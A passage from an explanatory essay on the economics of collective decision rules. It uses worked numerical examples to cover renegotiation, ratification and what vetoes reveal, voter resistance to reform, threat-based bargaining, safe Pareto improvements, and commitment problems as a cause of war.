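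The rule also stops working when Rosa has goods and wants to keep the rule. Because she doesn't propose a footpath, Sam realizes that she has goods. If his cellar is dry, he knows that telling the truth will bring a canal, worth 0 to him, and lying will bring a road, worth 1. He lies, and Rosa gets 4 instead of the 6.5 she expected from the rule. Before either learns anything, the original rule is worth 4 to Rosa and 1 to Sam. If they expect to reopen the decision, it is worth 3 to her and 1.5 to him, so the total falls from 5 to 4.5.

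A rule is durable if, whatever alternative someone puts to a vote against it, there is an equilibrium in which the alternative never gets everyone's vote. People might vote down an improvement just because they expect others to, so Holmstrom and Myerson also require each vote to make sense in case it turns out to be decisive. Some efficient rules pass this test. *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships* (Legros, 1989) gives conditions under which the partners in a firm can find an efficient decision rule that they won't later want to renegotiate through a mediator.

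A rule can be durable without guaranteeing that no one loses. For example, a rule that takes 5 from Tom and gives it to Rosa may be durable, because Rosa will never vote to replace it with anything worse for her.

### Signing before or after people know

Rosa and Sam's trouble comes from reopening the decision after they know their own situations. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, examines how the timing of people's commitment affects what they can achieve. If they can bind themselves to a rule before they receive private information, there are arguments that they can achieve an incentive-efficient result. If they start negotiating afterwards, each proposal or refusal may reveal information, which can make some of those results unattainable.

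Crawford also shows that at least one procedure for choosing a rule lets people who already know their types achieve the same incentive-efficient results they could have reached by committing before they learned them. The restriction therefore comes from how people negotiate as well as from what they know. But they need to agree on that procedure, or have someone impose it.

Signing early helps only if the parties can't later agree to cancel the contract. A court protects Rosa if Sam breaks the contract alone, but when both want a footpath, neither will go to court. Cramton and Palfrey (1990), in *Ratifiable Mechanisms*, discuss a clause that requires the parties to pay a large sum to an outsider if they ever renegotiate. The clause would deter them from renegotiating, so the outsider expects to receive nothing and would accept a small fee to cancel it. The clause therefore binds the parties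 only if the outsider refuses that fee.

### What a refusal reveals

Cramton and Palfrey study ratification, a vote on whether to adopt a rule or stay with the baseline, and set renegotiation aside. An outsider with no private information proposes the rule, so the proposal reveals nothing. The participants already know their types and vote at the same time. The rule binds them if they all vote yes; otherwise, they return to the baseline.

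The usual way to check the no-loss guarantee is to compare what each type expects from the rule with a fixed baseline payoff. This works when the baseline is something like keeping the piano. It can fail when the baseline is a competition, a lawsuit or a fight, because each person's payoff then depends on how the others act, which depends on what they believe. A veto gives the others evidence about the person who casts it, so it can change the baseline payoff.

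The others must then decide what to infer from a veto that nobody expected. For this, Cramton and Palfrey look for a "credible veto set". Suppose the others conclude that the vetoer's type belongs to some set *V*, and everyone then acts accordingly at the baseline. The set is credible if every type in *V* does at least as well by vetoing as by accepting, and every type outside it does at least as well by accepting. A rule is ratifiable if, for each person, either no credible veto set exists or there is one whose members are all indifferent between vetoing and accepting.

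Their main example is a cartel of two firms. The price is 1 minus the firms' total output. Each firm privately knows its cost per unit, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. At the baseline, each firm chooses its output without knowing the other's cost. Under the cartel, both report their costs, and the firm with the lower cost produces as a monopolist while the other produces nothing. They share the revenue in a way that makes honest reporting worthwhile.

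If a veto revealed nothing, every type of firm would want to join. Even the firm with the least to gain, which has a cost of 0.22, would expect a profit of 0.100 from the cartel and 0.093 from competing.

But firms with low costs gain less from the cartel than most firms with high costs, so the other firm may take a refusal as a sign of low costs. A low-cost rival produces a lot, and the best response is to produce less. The expected output of the firm that accepted the cartel falls from about 0.17 to 0.11, which leaves the firm that refused with a larger share of the market and a better price. Working out the profits in Cramton and Palfrey's model gives these figures, in thousandths:

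| Firm's cost | Joins the cartel | Refuses, nothing inferred | Refuses, other infers a low cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 188 | 172 | 198 |
| 0.22 | 100 | 93 | 112 |
| 0.444 | 49 | 37 | 49 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 4 | 9 |

In the last column, every firm with a cost below 0.444 does better to refuse, and every firm with a higher cost does better to join, even though refusing would make the others think its cost was lower. The inference is therefore correct, and the set of costs from 0 to 0.444 is credible. No other set is credible, so the cartel is not ratifiable, although it satisfies the guarantee as economists usually calculate it. Consumers benefit when the cartel fails, but they have no vote, and the guarantee would not have protected them from the cartel's prices.

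The result depends on what firms may infer from a veto. Under a weaker standard, the intuitive criterion, the accepting firm may attribute the veto to any type that could have gained from it under some belief, including a firm with a cost of 0.562. If the accepting firm believed its rival had that cost, it would produce enough to make refusal unprofitable for every type, and the cartel would survive. Cramton and Palfrey object that a firm with a cost of 0.562 would then have had no reason to refuse, so the belief attributes the veto to a firm that would not have cast it. The objection is persuasive for firms that reason this carefully, but a real firm surprised by a veto may assume that its rival has made a mistake.

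A refusal can also hurt the person who makes it. Suppose a seller and a buyer can go to arbitration if they reject a proposed rule for trading a piano. The arbitrator finds out what the piano is worth to each and splits the gain equally, but each side must pay £20 and both must agree to take part. The buyer values the piano at £800 and thinks the seller's value is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,200. His share of the gain would average £133, so he is willing to pay for arbitration.

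Sellers who value the piano highly gain least from the proposed rule, so a refusal suggests a high value. If the buyer concludes that the seller's value is at least £720, his expected share falls to about £3 and he declines arbitration. A seller with a value of exactly £720 would have gained £20 from arbitration after paying the fee. She now gets nothing, so she would have done better to accept any rule that offered her £1. Because refusing is less attractive, more rules satisfy the guarantee.

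Both effects can occur in the same industry. Suppose the two firms vote on a rule that any firm that produces must produce a small minimum quantity. A firm with very high costs would rather produce less, so it would refuse the rule if refusing revealed nothing. But the other firm would infer from a refusal that its rival's costs are high and would produce more, which makes refusing unprofitable. Cramton and Palfrey prove that such a rule is ratifiable if the minimum is low enough.

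Predicting who will resist a rule requires knowing how others would respond to a refusal, as well as what each person has now. If A turns down a coin toss for the universe, B may conclude that A is strong and give way, in which case A gains from refusing. But B may instead prepare harder for the fight, and A could then end up worse off.

### Proposals that some people will turn down

Cramton and Palfrey look for rules that everyone accepts. In 2011, Gorkem Celik and Michael Peters showed in *Equilibrium Rejection of a Mechanism* that some results can be achieved only by proposing a rule that some types will reject. A rejection reveals information before people act at the baseline and changes what they believe about one another's beliefs. These results combine the rule for those who accept with the altered baseline for those who don't. Celik and Peters also give a condition on the baseline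 under which a designer can safely consider only rules that everyone accepts.

A designer can also control what people learn after a veto. In *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment* (2022), participants have access to a signalling device. If anyone vetoes the proposed rule, everyone sees the signals before they turn to the baseline. If they all ratify it, they report their information to the rule. A well-chosen signal can make more rules acceptable by reducing the gain from a veto.

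This satisfies the no-loss guarantee in a way the guarantee's defenders may not like. The designer gets everyone's consent by making refusal worse, without offering anyone more. Even if everyone votes yes, people can end up worse off than they would have been if nobody had proposed the rule.

What a refusal reveals also depends on how many votes the proposal needs. Piazolo and Vanberg (2024) compare majority and unanimity rule in a two-period model. One person proposes a reform to two others, who privately know how willing they are to accept it. A responder can vote no to suggest that she is hard to please. If the proposer needs both votes, he may have to make her a better offer, but if he needs only one, he may leave her out and turn to the other responder. The veto therefore protects people who would lose from a reform, but it also gives others a reason to pretend that they would.

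### Choosing between rules

Suppose Rosa, Sam and Tom must choose how to decide on a project. The project is equally likely to be worth £3,000, £1,000, −£1,000 or −£3,000 to each of them. They could turn it down whatever its value, toss a coin or take a majority vote. They could also use a payment rule of the kind that Arrow, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet described, under which the project goes ahead exactly when its total value is positive. The table shows what each rule is worth to one of them if the others vote and report honestly.

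| Value of the project to this person | Always turn it down | Coin toss | Majority vote | Payment rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| −3 | 0 | −1.50 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Not yet known | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Before they know their values, all three would accept either a majority vote or the payment rule in place of the safe baseline of no project. Once they know, anyone with a negative value would veto both rules. The chance that all three have positive values, and so ratify either rule, is 1 in 8.

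The difficulty disappears if the baseline is a coin toss, because all three people then prefer a majority vote, whatever the project is worth to them. Even someone who would lose 3 is better off with a vote, since it gives her some influence over the result. People will ratify a rule more readily when the alternative could also hurt them.

In *Flip a Coin or Vote?* (2022), Timo Hoffmann and Sander Renes tested rules of these four types in a laboratory experiment. They found that participation constraints often kept groups from adopting a more efficient rule, and that these constraints loosened when the less efficient rule was risky.

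The payment rule is the best of the four in theory, but it performed less reliably than a simple majority vote. People also seemed to choose among the rules based on what they paid in the experiment rather than what they should pay in theory. The payment rule's average advantage over a majority vote in the table is only 0.03, so a few confused or dishonest reports could easily eliminate it.

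## Why people vote against reforms that would help most of them

In the last example, Rosa, Sam and Tom could not choose when they learned what the project was worth to them, but people can often choose to find out early. The original commenter in the 2013 discussion expected people to do this if an AI might leave some of them worse off, and to block the AI if they found that they would lose.

### Learning first and blocking later

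The canal that Rosa, Sam and Tom considered earlier shows how this strategy works. One owner will gain £14,000, one will lose £2,000 and one will lose £3,000. Each expects to gain £3,000, and each has a veto. Suppose that before they vote, any owner can secretly pay a surveyor to find out which of these outcomes will be theirs.

If the others sign without a survey, Rosa expects to gain 3 by doing the same. With a survey, she can sign if she has the harbour and veto the canal otherwise. That gives her a one in three chance of 14, or 4.67 on average, so she will buy a survey if it costs less than 1.67. Sam and Tom have the same reason to buy one. But two of the three owners always lose from the canal, so if all three buy surveys, someone always vetoes it.

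A survey also harms the owners who don't buy one. If Sam has bought a survey and still signs, he must have the harbour, so Rosa will lose 2 or 3. The table shows the best equilibrium at each price in which all three owners follow the same strategy.

| Price of a survey | Chance that each owner buys one | Chance that the canal goes ahead | What each owner expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than £1,667 | 0% | 100% | £3,000 |
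| £1,300 | 22% | 61% | £1,540 |
| £1,000 | 40% | 36% | £680 |
| £600 | 64% | 13% | £5 |
| free | 100% | 0% | £0 |

Cheaper surveys make all three owners worse off, although each of them would be glad of a discount that the others didn't get.

Supporters of the canal could try to keep surveyors away, just as the builders of an AI could keep its design secret, but secrecy works only until someone gets the information. Drawing lots for the route after everyone has signed is safer, because before then there is no chosen route for a surveyor to discover. Whoever fares worst under the route drawn will still have a reason to break the agreement.

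The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that information can make everyone worse off even if it is true, free and public. Suppose Rosa and Sam each have a crop worth £16,000, and a flood will destroy one of the two crops, with equal chances. Both dislike risk, and their utility is the square root of their income in thousands of pounds. If they agree to share whatever survives, each gets £8,000, which gives a utility of 2.83. Without an agreement, each has an even chance of a utility of 4 or 0, so their expected utility is 2.

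An accurate flood forecast would stop the two farmers from agreeing to share their crops, because whichever farmer was going to be spared would refuse. Measured before the forecast arrives, each farmer's expected utility therefore falls from 2.83 to 2. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. The same forecast would do no harm if it came after the farmers had signed a binding agreement, and it might help them save part of the crop.

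### When only some of the winners know

Under majority rule, one informed loser can't block a reform alone, but partial knowledge can still defeat a reform that would help most people. Suppose a reform would give 51 of 100 voters 5 each and cost the other 49 voters 1 each, for a total gain of 206. Forty-nine of the winners know who they are. The remaining 51 voters know only that two of them will win and 49 will lose, so each expects

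(2 × 5 − 49 × 1) / 51 ≈ −0.76.

They vote no, and the reform fails by 51 votes to 49, even though everyone knows that a majority would gain, and even if nobody minds risk.

*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) identified this effect. In its example, 60 percent of people work in a sector that would lose from a reform. A third of them would move to the other sector and gain 0.2 each, while the rest would lose 0.2 each. Everyone in the losing sector therefore expects to lose 0.067, and they outvote the other 40 percent, who are certain to gain 0.2 each. The reform would have raised total income and left 60 percent of people better off.

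In the example with 100 voters, the result depends on how many of the 51 winners can identify themselves before the vote.

| Winners who know | What each other voter expects | Votes for the reform | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.06 | 100 | passes |
| 20 | +1.33 | 100 | passes |
| 41 | +0.02 | 100 | passes |
| 42 | −0.07 | 42 | fails |
| 49 | −0.76 | 49 | fails |
| 51 | −1 | 51 | passes |

Each time another winner learns that they will gain from the reform, the prospects of everyone who still doesn't know their own outcome get worse. When 41 winners know, everyone votes for the reform, but when 42 know, it loses by 16 votes. It passes again once all the winners know, because they are a majority.

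The 49 known winners could get the reform passed by paying 1 each into a fund for the other 51 before the vote. Each uncertain voter would receive 0.96 and then expect to gain 0.20 overall. A promise to pay after the vote would be worth less, since by then the winners would have enough votes to cancel it.

### Why an unwanted reform can survive

If a government imposes the reform without a vote, everyone finds out whether they gain or lose. The 51 winners can then defeat any attempt to repeal it. Fernandez and Rodrik use this to explain a pattern in trade policy. Authoritarian governments opened up trade in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, in Chile in the 1970s and in Turkey in the 1980s. Business opposed these reforms at first but later became their strongest defender.

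The pattern fits the theory, but firms might also have defended free trade because they had by then invested in exporting. And the later support doesn't mean that the reform met the no-loss guarantee. In the example, 49 people remain worse off than before the reform, however often the other 51 vote to keep it.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to accept a reform that most of them will regret. In another example from Fernandez and Rodrik, 10 percent of voters know that they will gain 0.3. Another 20 percent will gain the same amount and 70 percent will lose 0.067, but no one in these two groups knows which group they are in. Each of them expects to gain 0.015, so everyone votes for the reform, and 70 percent of voters lose.

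Voters can repeal a reform that turns out to hurt most of them. If they reject a reform that would have helped most of them, they are less likely to correct the mistake, because they don't learn whether they would have gained and so have no reason to vote differently next time. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that uncertainty favours the status quo in the long run.

The prospect of repeal can also make people reject a reform. Suppose a worker must spend 3 on retraining to earn an extra 2 a year under the new policy. The worker gains if the policy lasts two years but loses if voters repeal it after one. Workers who expect a repeal may therefore vote against a reform they would support if it were permanent.

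Ciccone (2001), in a critique also called *Resistance to Reform*, argues that uncertainty may help good reforms as much as it hinders them. If all voters are equally uncertain, each expects the average gain, so they reject a reform only if it would lower total income. Suppose 51 of 100 people would gain 1 each and 49 would lose 5 each. If people know their positions, the reform passes by two votes and lowers total income by 194. If nobody knows, each expects to lose 1.94, and they all reject it. In Fernandez and Rodrik's example, uncertainty does harm because some people know much more about their own prospects than others do.

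Ciccone also questions whether their model of trade reform shows any bias towards the status quo. In the model, a tariff cut raises wages in one sector, and workers elsewhere can pay to move into it. Some workers who would have voted against the cut if they had known their own moving costs will still move once it is in place, and then vote to keep it. A reform can therefore last even if fully informed voters would have rejected it. This is a strong objection to the claim of a general bias, but it does not affect the 51-to-49 example.

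### Taking other people's support as a warning

In that example, there were certain to be known winners, but in some votes the mere possibility that others know more is enough to defeat a reform. *The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2025) shows this with three voters, again called Rosa, Sam and Tom. Under a reform, two of them would gain 2 each and the third would lose 3, and each is equally likely to be the loser. Each therefore expects to gain 1/3, and they would all vote yes if they all knew that nobody had further information.

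Now suppose each voter has a 1 percent chance of privately learning their own payoff. Rosa has learned nothing, and she expects Sam and Tom to vote yes only if they have learned that they will win. Her vote matters only when one of them votes yes and the other votes no. In that case, the yes voter must be a winner, and the no voter has almost certainly learned nothing, just like her. One winning position and one losing position remain for Rosa and the no voter, so her chance of winning is about one half rather than two thirds. Her expected payoff is about 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so she votes no.

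Sam and Tom reason the same way, so Rosa is right about what they would do. The reform then passes only if both winners have learned that they will win, a 1 in 10,000 chance. But 97 percent of the time nobody has learned anything, and all three would have voted yes if they had known that.

In another equilibrium, the reform nearly always passes. If uninformed people vote yes, the only no vote comes from someone who has learned that they will lose. If Rosa's vote decides the outcome, she can infer that she will gain, so she votes yes. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what voters expect of one another.

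Ali and colleagues prove that the risk of voters rejecting a reform that would help most of them depends on whether good news for one voter is bad news for the others. If a reform will make either almost everyone better off or almost everyone worse off, learning that someone else will gain is encouraging. But when the number of winners is fixed, each winner a voter hears about lowers that voter's own chance of gaining. This discouragement is more likely to defeat a reform when the losses are large compared with the gains.

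News about who is most likely to gain from a reform can lead people to vote against it even when it would help most of them, but news only about how many will gain can't. Someone who wants people to accept a new rule therefore has a reason to publish its overall effects early and to be careful with lists of likely beneficiaries. A guarantee that no one's expected utility falls would remove the problem, since no one would need to worry about what another person's support implied.

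Ali and colleagues connect their theory to the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which the Leave campaign treated the elite's resistance to leaving as evidence that ordinary people would benefit. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show that voters reasoned this way. Many may simply distrust elites, and psychologists usually treat the belief that one person's gain is another's loss as a trait.

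### Trying a reform to find out who gains

People can often learn how a reform affects them only by trying it. In *Learning While Voting*, Strulovici (2010) studies groups that vote repeatedly on whether to continue such a trial. Voters face two risks. In what he calls the loser trap, the winners become a majority and can impose the reform permanently on the losers. In winner frustration, too few people have discovered that they are winners, so those who are still unsure can end the reform for everyone.

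His example is a village that can either divide its earnings equally or let people keep what they earn. Suppose equal division gives each villager 1 a year. If they keep their own earnings, talented villagers make a sale worth 4 every two years on average, while the others never sell anything. Each villager has a 60 percent chance of being talented, and a first sale proves it. Villagers who haven't sold anything grow steadily more pessimistic about being talented.

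A villager who could decide for herself alone would be patient. Let *p* be her current probability of being talented, and suppose she discounts future income at 10 percent a year. A trial brings in 2*p* a year on average. It also gives her a chance of 0.5*p* a year of discovering her talent, which would raise her income by 1 a year for ever and so be worth 10. She should continue as long as

2*p* + 5*p* > 1,

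or until *p* falls to 1/7. If she still hasn't sold anything, this takes about 4.4 years.

In a very large village, her vote has almost no influence on what happens later, so she can't count on using what she learns. Strulovici proves that as the group grows, voters come to behave as if learning had no value. She therefore votes to continue only while 2*p is greater than 1. For unsuccessful villagers, 2*p falls to 1 after about ten months. By then, one villager in five has made a sale, and the other four vote to end the trial. If they had continued permanently, the village would have earned 1.2 per person each year instead of 1, though the 40 percent without talent would have earned nothing.

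Requiring unanimity to continue the reform removes the loser trap, since anyone can end the reform by voting no. But it makes winner frustration worse, because the winners can keep the reform only if everyone turns out to be a winner. Requiring unanimity to end the reform has the opposite effect. Under majority rule, the two risks can lead a group to reject a reform with a higher expected payoff than the status quo. Strulovici proves that this can't happen under unanimity.

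Someone else's success encourages the villagers who are still unsure. If Sam makes a sale, Rosa learns nothing about her own talent, but if she turns out to be talented too, Sam will vote with her to keep the reform. This reverses the effect in Ali and colleagues' example, where one person's success made another's less likely.

Strulovici proposes raising the number of votes needed to continue the trial as time passes, on a schedule the group fixes at the start. In the village, the trial should continue only if about 24 percent of people have made a sale after one year, 38 percent after two and 52 percent after four. A low threshold at first gives people time to discover their talents, and a higher one later stops the trial if too few have done so. Strulovici shows that, in his basic model, the right schedule gives the group the largest expected total. It doesn't protect people who turn out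 to have no talent, who could have relied on equal division if the trial had ended sooner.

Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2020), in *Collective experimentation*, tested a simple version of this problem in the laboratory. Majority rule did better than the rule that was best in theory, which allowed no votes in the middle of the trial. Their explanation is that majority rule seems to lead to better results when people make mistakes, so a voting schedule that suits perfectly rational voters may be too rigid for real ones.

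### What the voting models leave out

Fernandez and Rodrik assume that voting costs nothing. Their result also depends on people who care more having no easy way to gain more influence, such as unobstructed lobbying. In a 2005 paper, *Uncertainty and Resistance to Reform in Laboratory Participation Games*, the economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui changed the first assumption. Subjects in their experiment had to pay to take part, which gave each of them a reason to leave participation to others on the same side. Paying could still be worthwhile for a subject whose participation was likely enough to change the outcome.

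In the example with 100 voters, a charge of 0.1 for voting would deter the reform's opponents more than the supporters who know they will gain. An uncertain voter who expects to lose 0.76 should pay only if she has at least a 13 percent chance of deciding the result, while a 2 percent chance is enough for someone certain to gain 5. A charge can give some weight to how much people care, but it also keeps people with small but real losses from voting.

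Voters may also care about one another. An uncertain voter who expects to lose 0.76 knows that the reform would bring the other 99 people about 207 in total. If each pound they gain is worth even half a penny to her, she should vote yes. But a voter who dislikes inequality may vote no despite expecting to gain, because the reform leaves the winners 6 better off relative to the losers than before.

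In laboratory experiments, many subjects who stood to lose from a reform voted for it because they valued the total gain, while many potential winners opposed it because they disliked the inequality. Overall, concern for others reduced the bias against reform that uncertainty had caused. Models that assume purely selfish voters may therefore overestimate resistance to reforms with large total gains and underestimate it when the gains are very unequal.

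People also misjudge how a reform will change behaviour. Suppose Rosa and Sam fish in the same lake. If both fish lightly, each earns 8, and if both fish heavily, each earns 4. If only one fishes heavily, that person earns 10 and the other earns 2. Each earns more by fishing heavily whatever the other does, so both do, and each earns 4. A fine of 3 for heavy fishing would make fishing lightly pay better for each of them, so each would earn 8 and neither would pay the fine. But if Rosa assumes that both will keep fishing heavily, she thinks the fine will reduce her income from 4 to 1, and she votes against it.

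*The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment in which a majority of subjects voted against policies that imposed a direct cost but would have left them better off once everyone adjusted their behavior. A rule can therefore guarantee that no one's expected utility falls and still face opposition from people who wrongly expect to lose.

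Some opposition to seemingly harmless reforms is better informed. Stiglitz (2017), in *Countering the Power of Vested Interests*, recalls his earlier explanation that voters correctly see a reform as one move in a long game, which can change people's beliefs or the coalitions they form. For example, the shared reform would raise Sam's income from 10 to 12. But if Rosa and Tom became allies while working on it, and later outvoted him and took 4, he would end up with 8. He would then be right to oppose the reform, even though it satisfies the guarantee on its own.

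## Threats, sabotage and promises that may not be kept

Sam opposed the shared reform because of what Rosa and Tom might do once it was in place. People can also act before a rule applies, by changing the baseline it uses to measure gains and losses. If a rule protects B only up to B's chance of winning a fight, A has a reason to reduce that chance.

### Threats that move the baseline

The bargaining solution that Nash published in 1950 takes the baseline as given. In a later model, Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, let people influence it through threats. The game has four steps:

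1. Each player commits to a threat, which that player must carry out if they fail to agree.
2. The players tell each other their threats.
3. Each separately demands a certain utility.
4. If some deal meets both demands, each gets what they asked for. If not, they carry out their threats.

The game is easiest to solve from the end. Once the threats are fixed, the result of carrying them out is the baseline. Many pairs of demands could then be in equilibrium, because if B demands 0.4 of something, A can do no better than demand the other 0.6. Nash chose among them by supposing that the players are slightly unsure which demands are feasible. As that uncertainty shrinks, the demands approach the deal that maximizes the product of the players' gains over the baseline. The players can foresee this, so each chooses the threat that will get them the best deal.

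For A and B, let *a* and *b* be their chances of winning a fight in which both carry out their threats. The Nash solution then makes paperclips with probability

*p* = (1 + *a* − *b*)/2.

Only the difference between *a* and *b* matters, so a threat benefits the side that makes it whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more.

Suppose A can rig B's steelworks to explode if they fight. This would cut B's chance of winning by 0.2, but the debris would also cut A's by 0.05. B can rig A's steelworks too, which would cut A's chance by 0.15 and B's own by 0.1.

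| Who makes a threat | Chances in a fight (A, B) | Settlement (A, B) | Values of *p* the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| A only | 0.25, 0.10 | 0.575, 0.425 | 0.25 to 0.90 |
| B only | 0.15, 0.20 | 0.475, 0.525 | 0.15 to 0.80 |
| Both | 0.10, 0 | 0.550, 0.450 | 0.10 to 1 |

Each side does better by making its threat, whatever the other does, so both rig the steelworks. They then settle and nothing explodes, but A has gained 0.05 at B's expense. The no-loss guarantee also no longer protects B, because it now allows an outcome in which paperclips are certain to be made.

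Preparing a threat can be wasteful even if nobody carries it out. Suppose rigging the steelworks carries a 2 percent risk of an accident that would leave the universe useless to both. If only A can make a threat, its expected utility is still 0.98 × 0.575 ≈ 0.56, more than the 0.5 it would get without one. B's expected utility falls to 0.42, and the total falls from 1 to 0.98.

Rules that give one side the whole gain reward sabotage even more. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the constrained sum gave *p* = 0.7, the highest value B's baseline allowed. If A cuts B's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.1, the same rule gives *p* = 0.9.

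Nash's model depends on something forcing the players to carry out their threats. Once talks have failed, A would rather fight normally, with a 0.3 chance of winning, than set off an explosion that lowers that chance to 0.25. If B knows that nothing forces A to carry out the threat, B can ignore it. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when two people deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts. In a single dispute over the universe, A would need something like an automatic trigger to make its threat credible.

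### Making threats less rewarding

One remedy is to fix the baseline at an earlier date. If the rule uses the chances from before anyone touched the steelworks, *p* must stay between 0.3 and 0.7, and the Nash solution remains 0.5. Someone has to know what the chances were on that date. If the rule's designers announce the date in advance, people will hurry to finish their sabotage before it. The designers must also be able to hold people to the old baseline after their real prospects change. If A invents a weapon that raises its chance to 0.8, no lottery that the old baseline allows is as good for A as fighting.

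A second remedy is to ignore only harm that people do for leverage. The baseline is then what would have happened if nobody had expected to bargain, so A's new weapon might count but the rigged steelworks would not. This requires information about motives, which people can disguise. A might build a smelter that poisons B's mine and say that it needed the steel. One sign of leverage is that an action leaves whoever takes it worse off unless the other side gives way, as the explosives do. But that test misses sabotage that also benefits the saboteur in other ways.

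Ignoring a threat requires commitment too. If A has already bound itself to set off the explosives, B gets 0.425 by giving in and 0.1 by refusing. B can deter A only if A knows before installing the explosives that B will refuse.

In 2021 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a third approach, the safe Pareto improvement. It leaves people free to make threats but makes failed negotiations less destructive. Suppose A and B each send a delegate who can insist or yield. If both delegates insist, the two sides fight and destroy so much that neither can win.

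| | B's delegate insists | B's delegate yields |
|---|---|---|
| A's delegate insists | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| A's delegate yields | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.5 |

In the equilibrium where both delegates follow the same strategy, each insists 20 percent of the time, and A and B each expect 0.48. Suppose A and B agree that if both delegates insist, they will fight without explosives, an outcome worth 0.3 to each. If the delegates know this, they have less to fear from a deadlock and insist half the time. A and B then expect only 0.45 each, so agreeing to a milder conflict leaves both worse off.

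They can avoid this by instructing the delegates to bargain as if a deadlock still gave both sides 0. The delegates then insist as often as before, but in the 4 percent of cases that end in deadlock, each side gets 0.3 instead of 0, which raises its expected utility to 0.492. This guarantees ex post that neither side ends up worse off than it would have under the delegates' original behaviour, whatever that was, so nobody needs to predict how often they will insist.

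The method assumes that the delegates will treat the new game like the old one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formally assumes that if two games have the same structure and neither contains a move that is always worse than another, people play them in corresponding ways. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) uses such correspondences to show that one game's outcome is always better than another's, even when both have several equilibria and nobody knows which will occur.

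A and B must also be able to commit to the instructions and check that the other side has followed them, because once a deadlock does less harm, each would like to send a tougher delegate. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* studies commitments that people can verify after the fact. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the players act through computer programs that can respond to each other's code. If the programs' default choices would lead to a wasteful result, they switch to one that is better for both players. This requires each side to reveal its program and be unable to change it later.

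A safe Pareto improvement doesn't reverse the gains from threats. If A's delegate insists and B's yields, A still gets 0.6. The new arrangement won't make B worse off than B would have been without it, but it doesn't protect B from the effects of A's original threat.

### Promises that the winners could break

Rosa made the lopsided reform acceptable to Tom by promising him part of her gain. But if the reform gives her control of the courts or the police, she can then break her promise. Tom therefore has a reason to block the reform, even though she could easily afford to pay him.

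Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, uses the same problem to explain why states fight costly wars when some settlement would be better for both. He also points to private information about strength. He is less convinced by a third explanation, that some disputed issues can't be divided, because states can usually offer side payments, take turns or draw lots.

In an example based on his model, two states, North and South, dispute a province that yields revenue of 1 a year. Each year North proposes how to divide the revenue, and South either accepts or goes to war. A war costs each side 1, and the winner keeps the province for ever. Both states value next year's revenue at 90 percent of this year's, so owning the province for ever is worth 10. North's chance of winning a war is 0.3 this year and 0.7 in every later year.

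If South fights now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If it waits, a war next year would be worth only 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, so North will offer just enough to match that, 0.2 a year. Even if North gives up all of this year's revenue, South gets only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 by waiting. South therefore fights, and North expects 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2.

A permanent split of 65 percent for South and 35 percent for North would be worth 6.5 and 3.5, so both would prefer it to war. But North can't bind itself to keep to this split once it is stronger. South doesn't fight because it expects North to attack later. It fights to avoid the peace that it would then have to accept. In general, war follows if

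δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are North's chances of winning now and later, *c* is South's cost of war and δ is the value of next year's revenue relative to this year's. Here the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.01.

North might avoid the war by giving up some of its future strength. South could also prevent it by binding itself to fight next year if North demanded more, since North would then have no reason to raise its demands.

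A concession can cause the shift in power. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have considered necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon says that Stalin's inability to commit may have contributed to the war, and that private information also caused difficulties. He adds that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession would cause a large jump in power. That suggests introducing a rule in small steps and compensating the losers at each one, while they can still stop the next.

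*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states competing to develop advanced AI.

### Rulers who block growth

In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) explain that rulers sometimes block technologies that would increase their own tax revenue because they fear losing power. They call this fear the political replacement effect.

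In their model, a ruler taxes citizens and decides whether to adopt a technology that multiplies output by α. The citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler, at a cost that depends partly on chance. They are less likely to replace a ruler who makes them richer, but the new technology also causes upheaval, which makes replacement easier. The ruler adopts it if

α · *P*(½ + μ) ≥ *P*(½ + γμ − (α − 1)).

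The left side is the ruler's chance of staying in power after adopting the technology, multiplied by the increase in revenue, and the right side is the chance of staying in power without it. Here μ measures how secure the ruler is, γ measures how much of that security the technology would destroy, and *P* keeps the chances between 0 and 1. The term α − 1 appears because citizens can get the technology from a new ruler instead.

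The next table assumes that the technology raises output by 10 percent and that γ is 3.

| Security (μ) | Chance of staying after adoption | Chance multiplied by 1.1 | Chance of staying without adoption | Ruler's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.55 | 40% | adopts |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.66 | 70% | blocks |
| 0.2 | 70% | 0.77 | 100% | blocks |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.10 | 100% | adopts |

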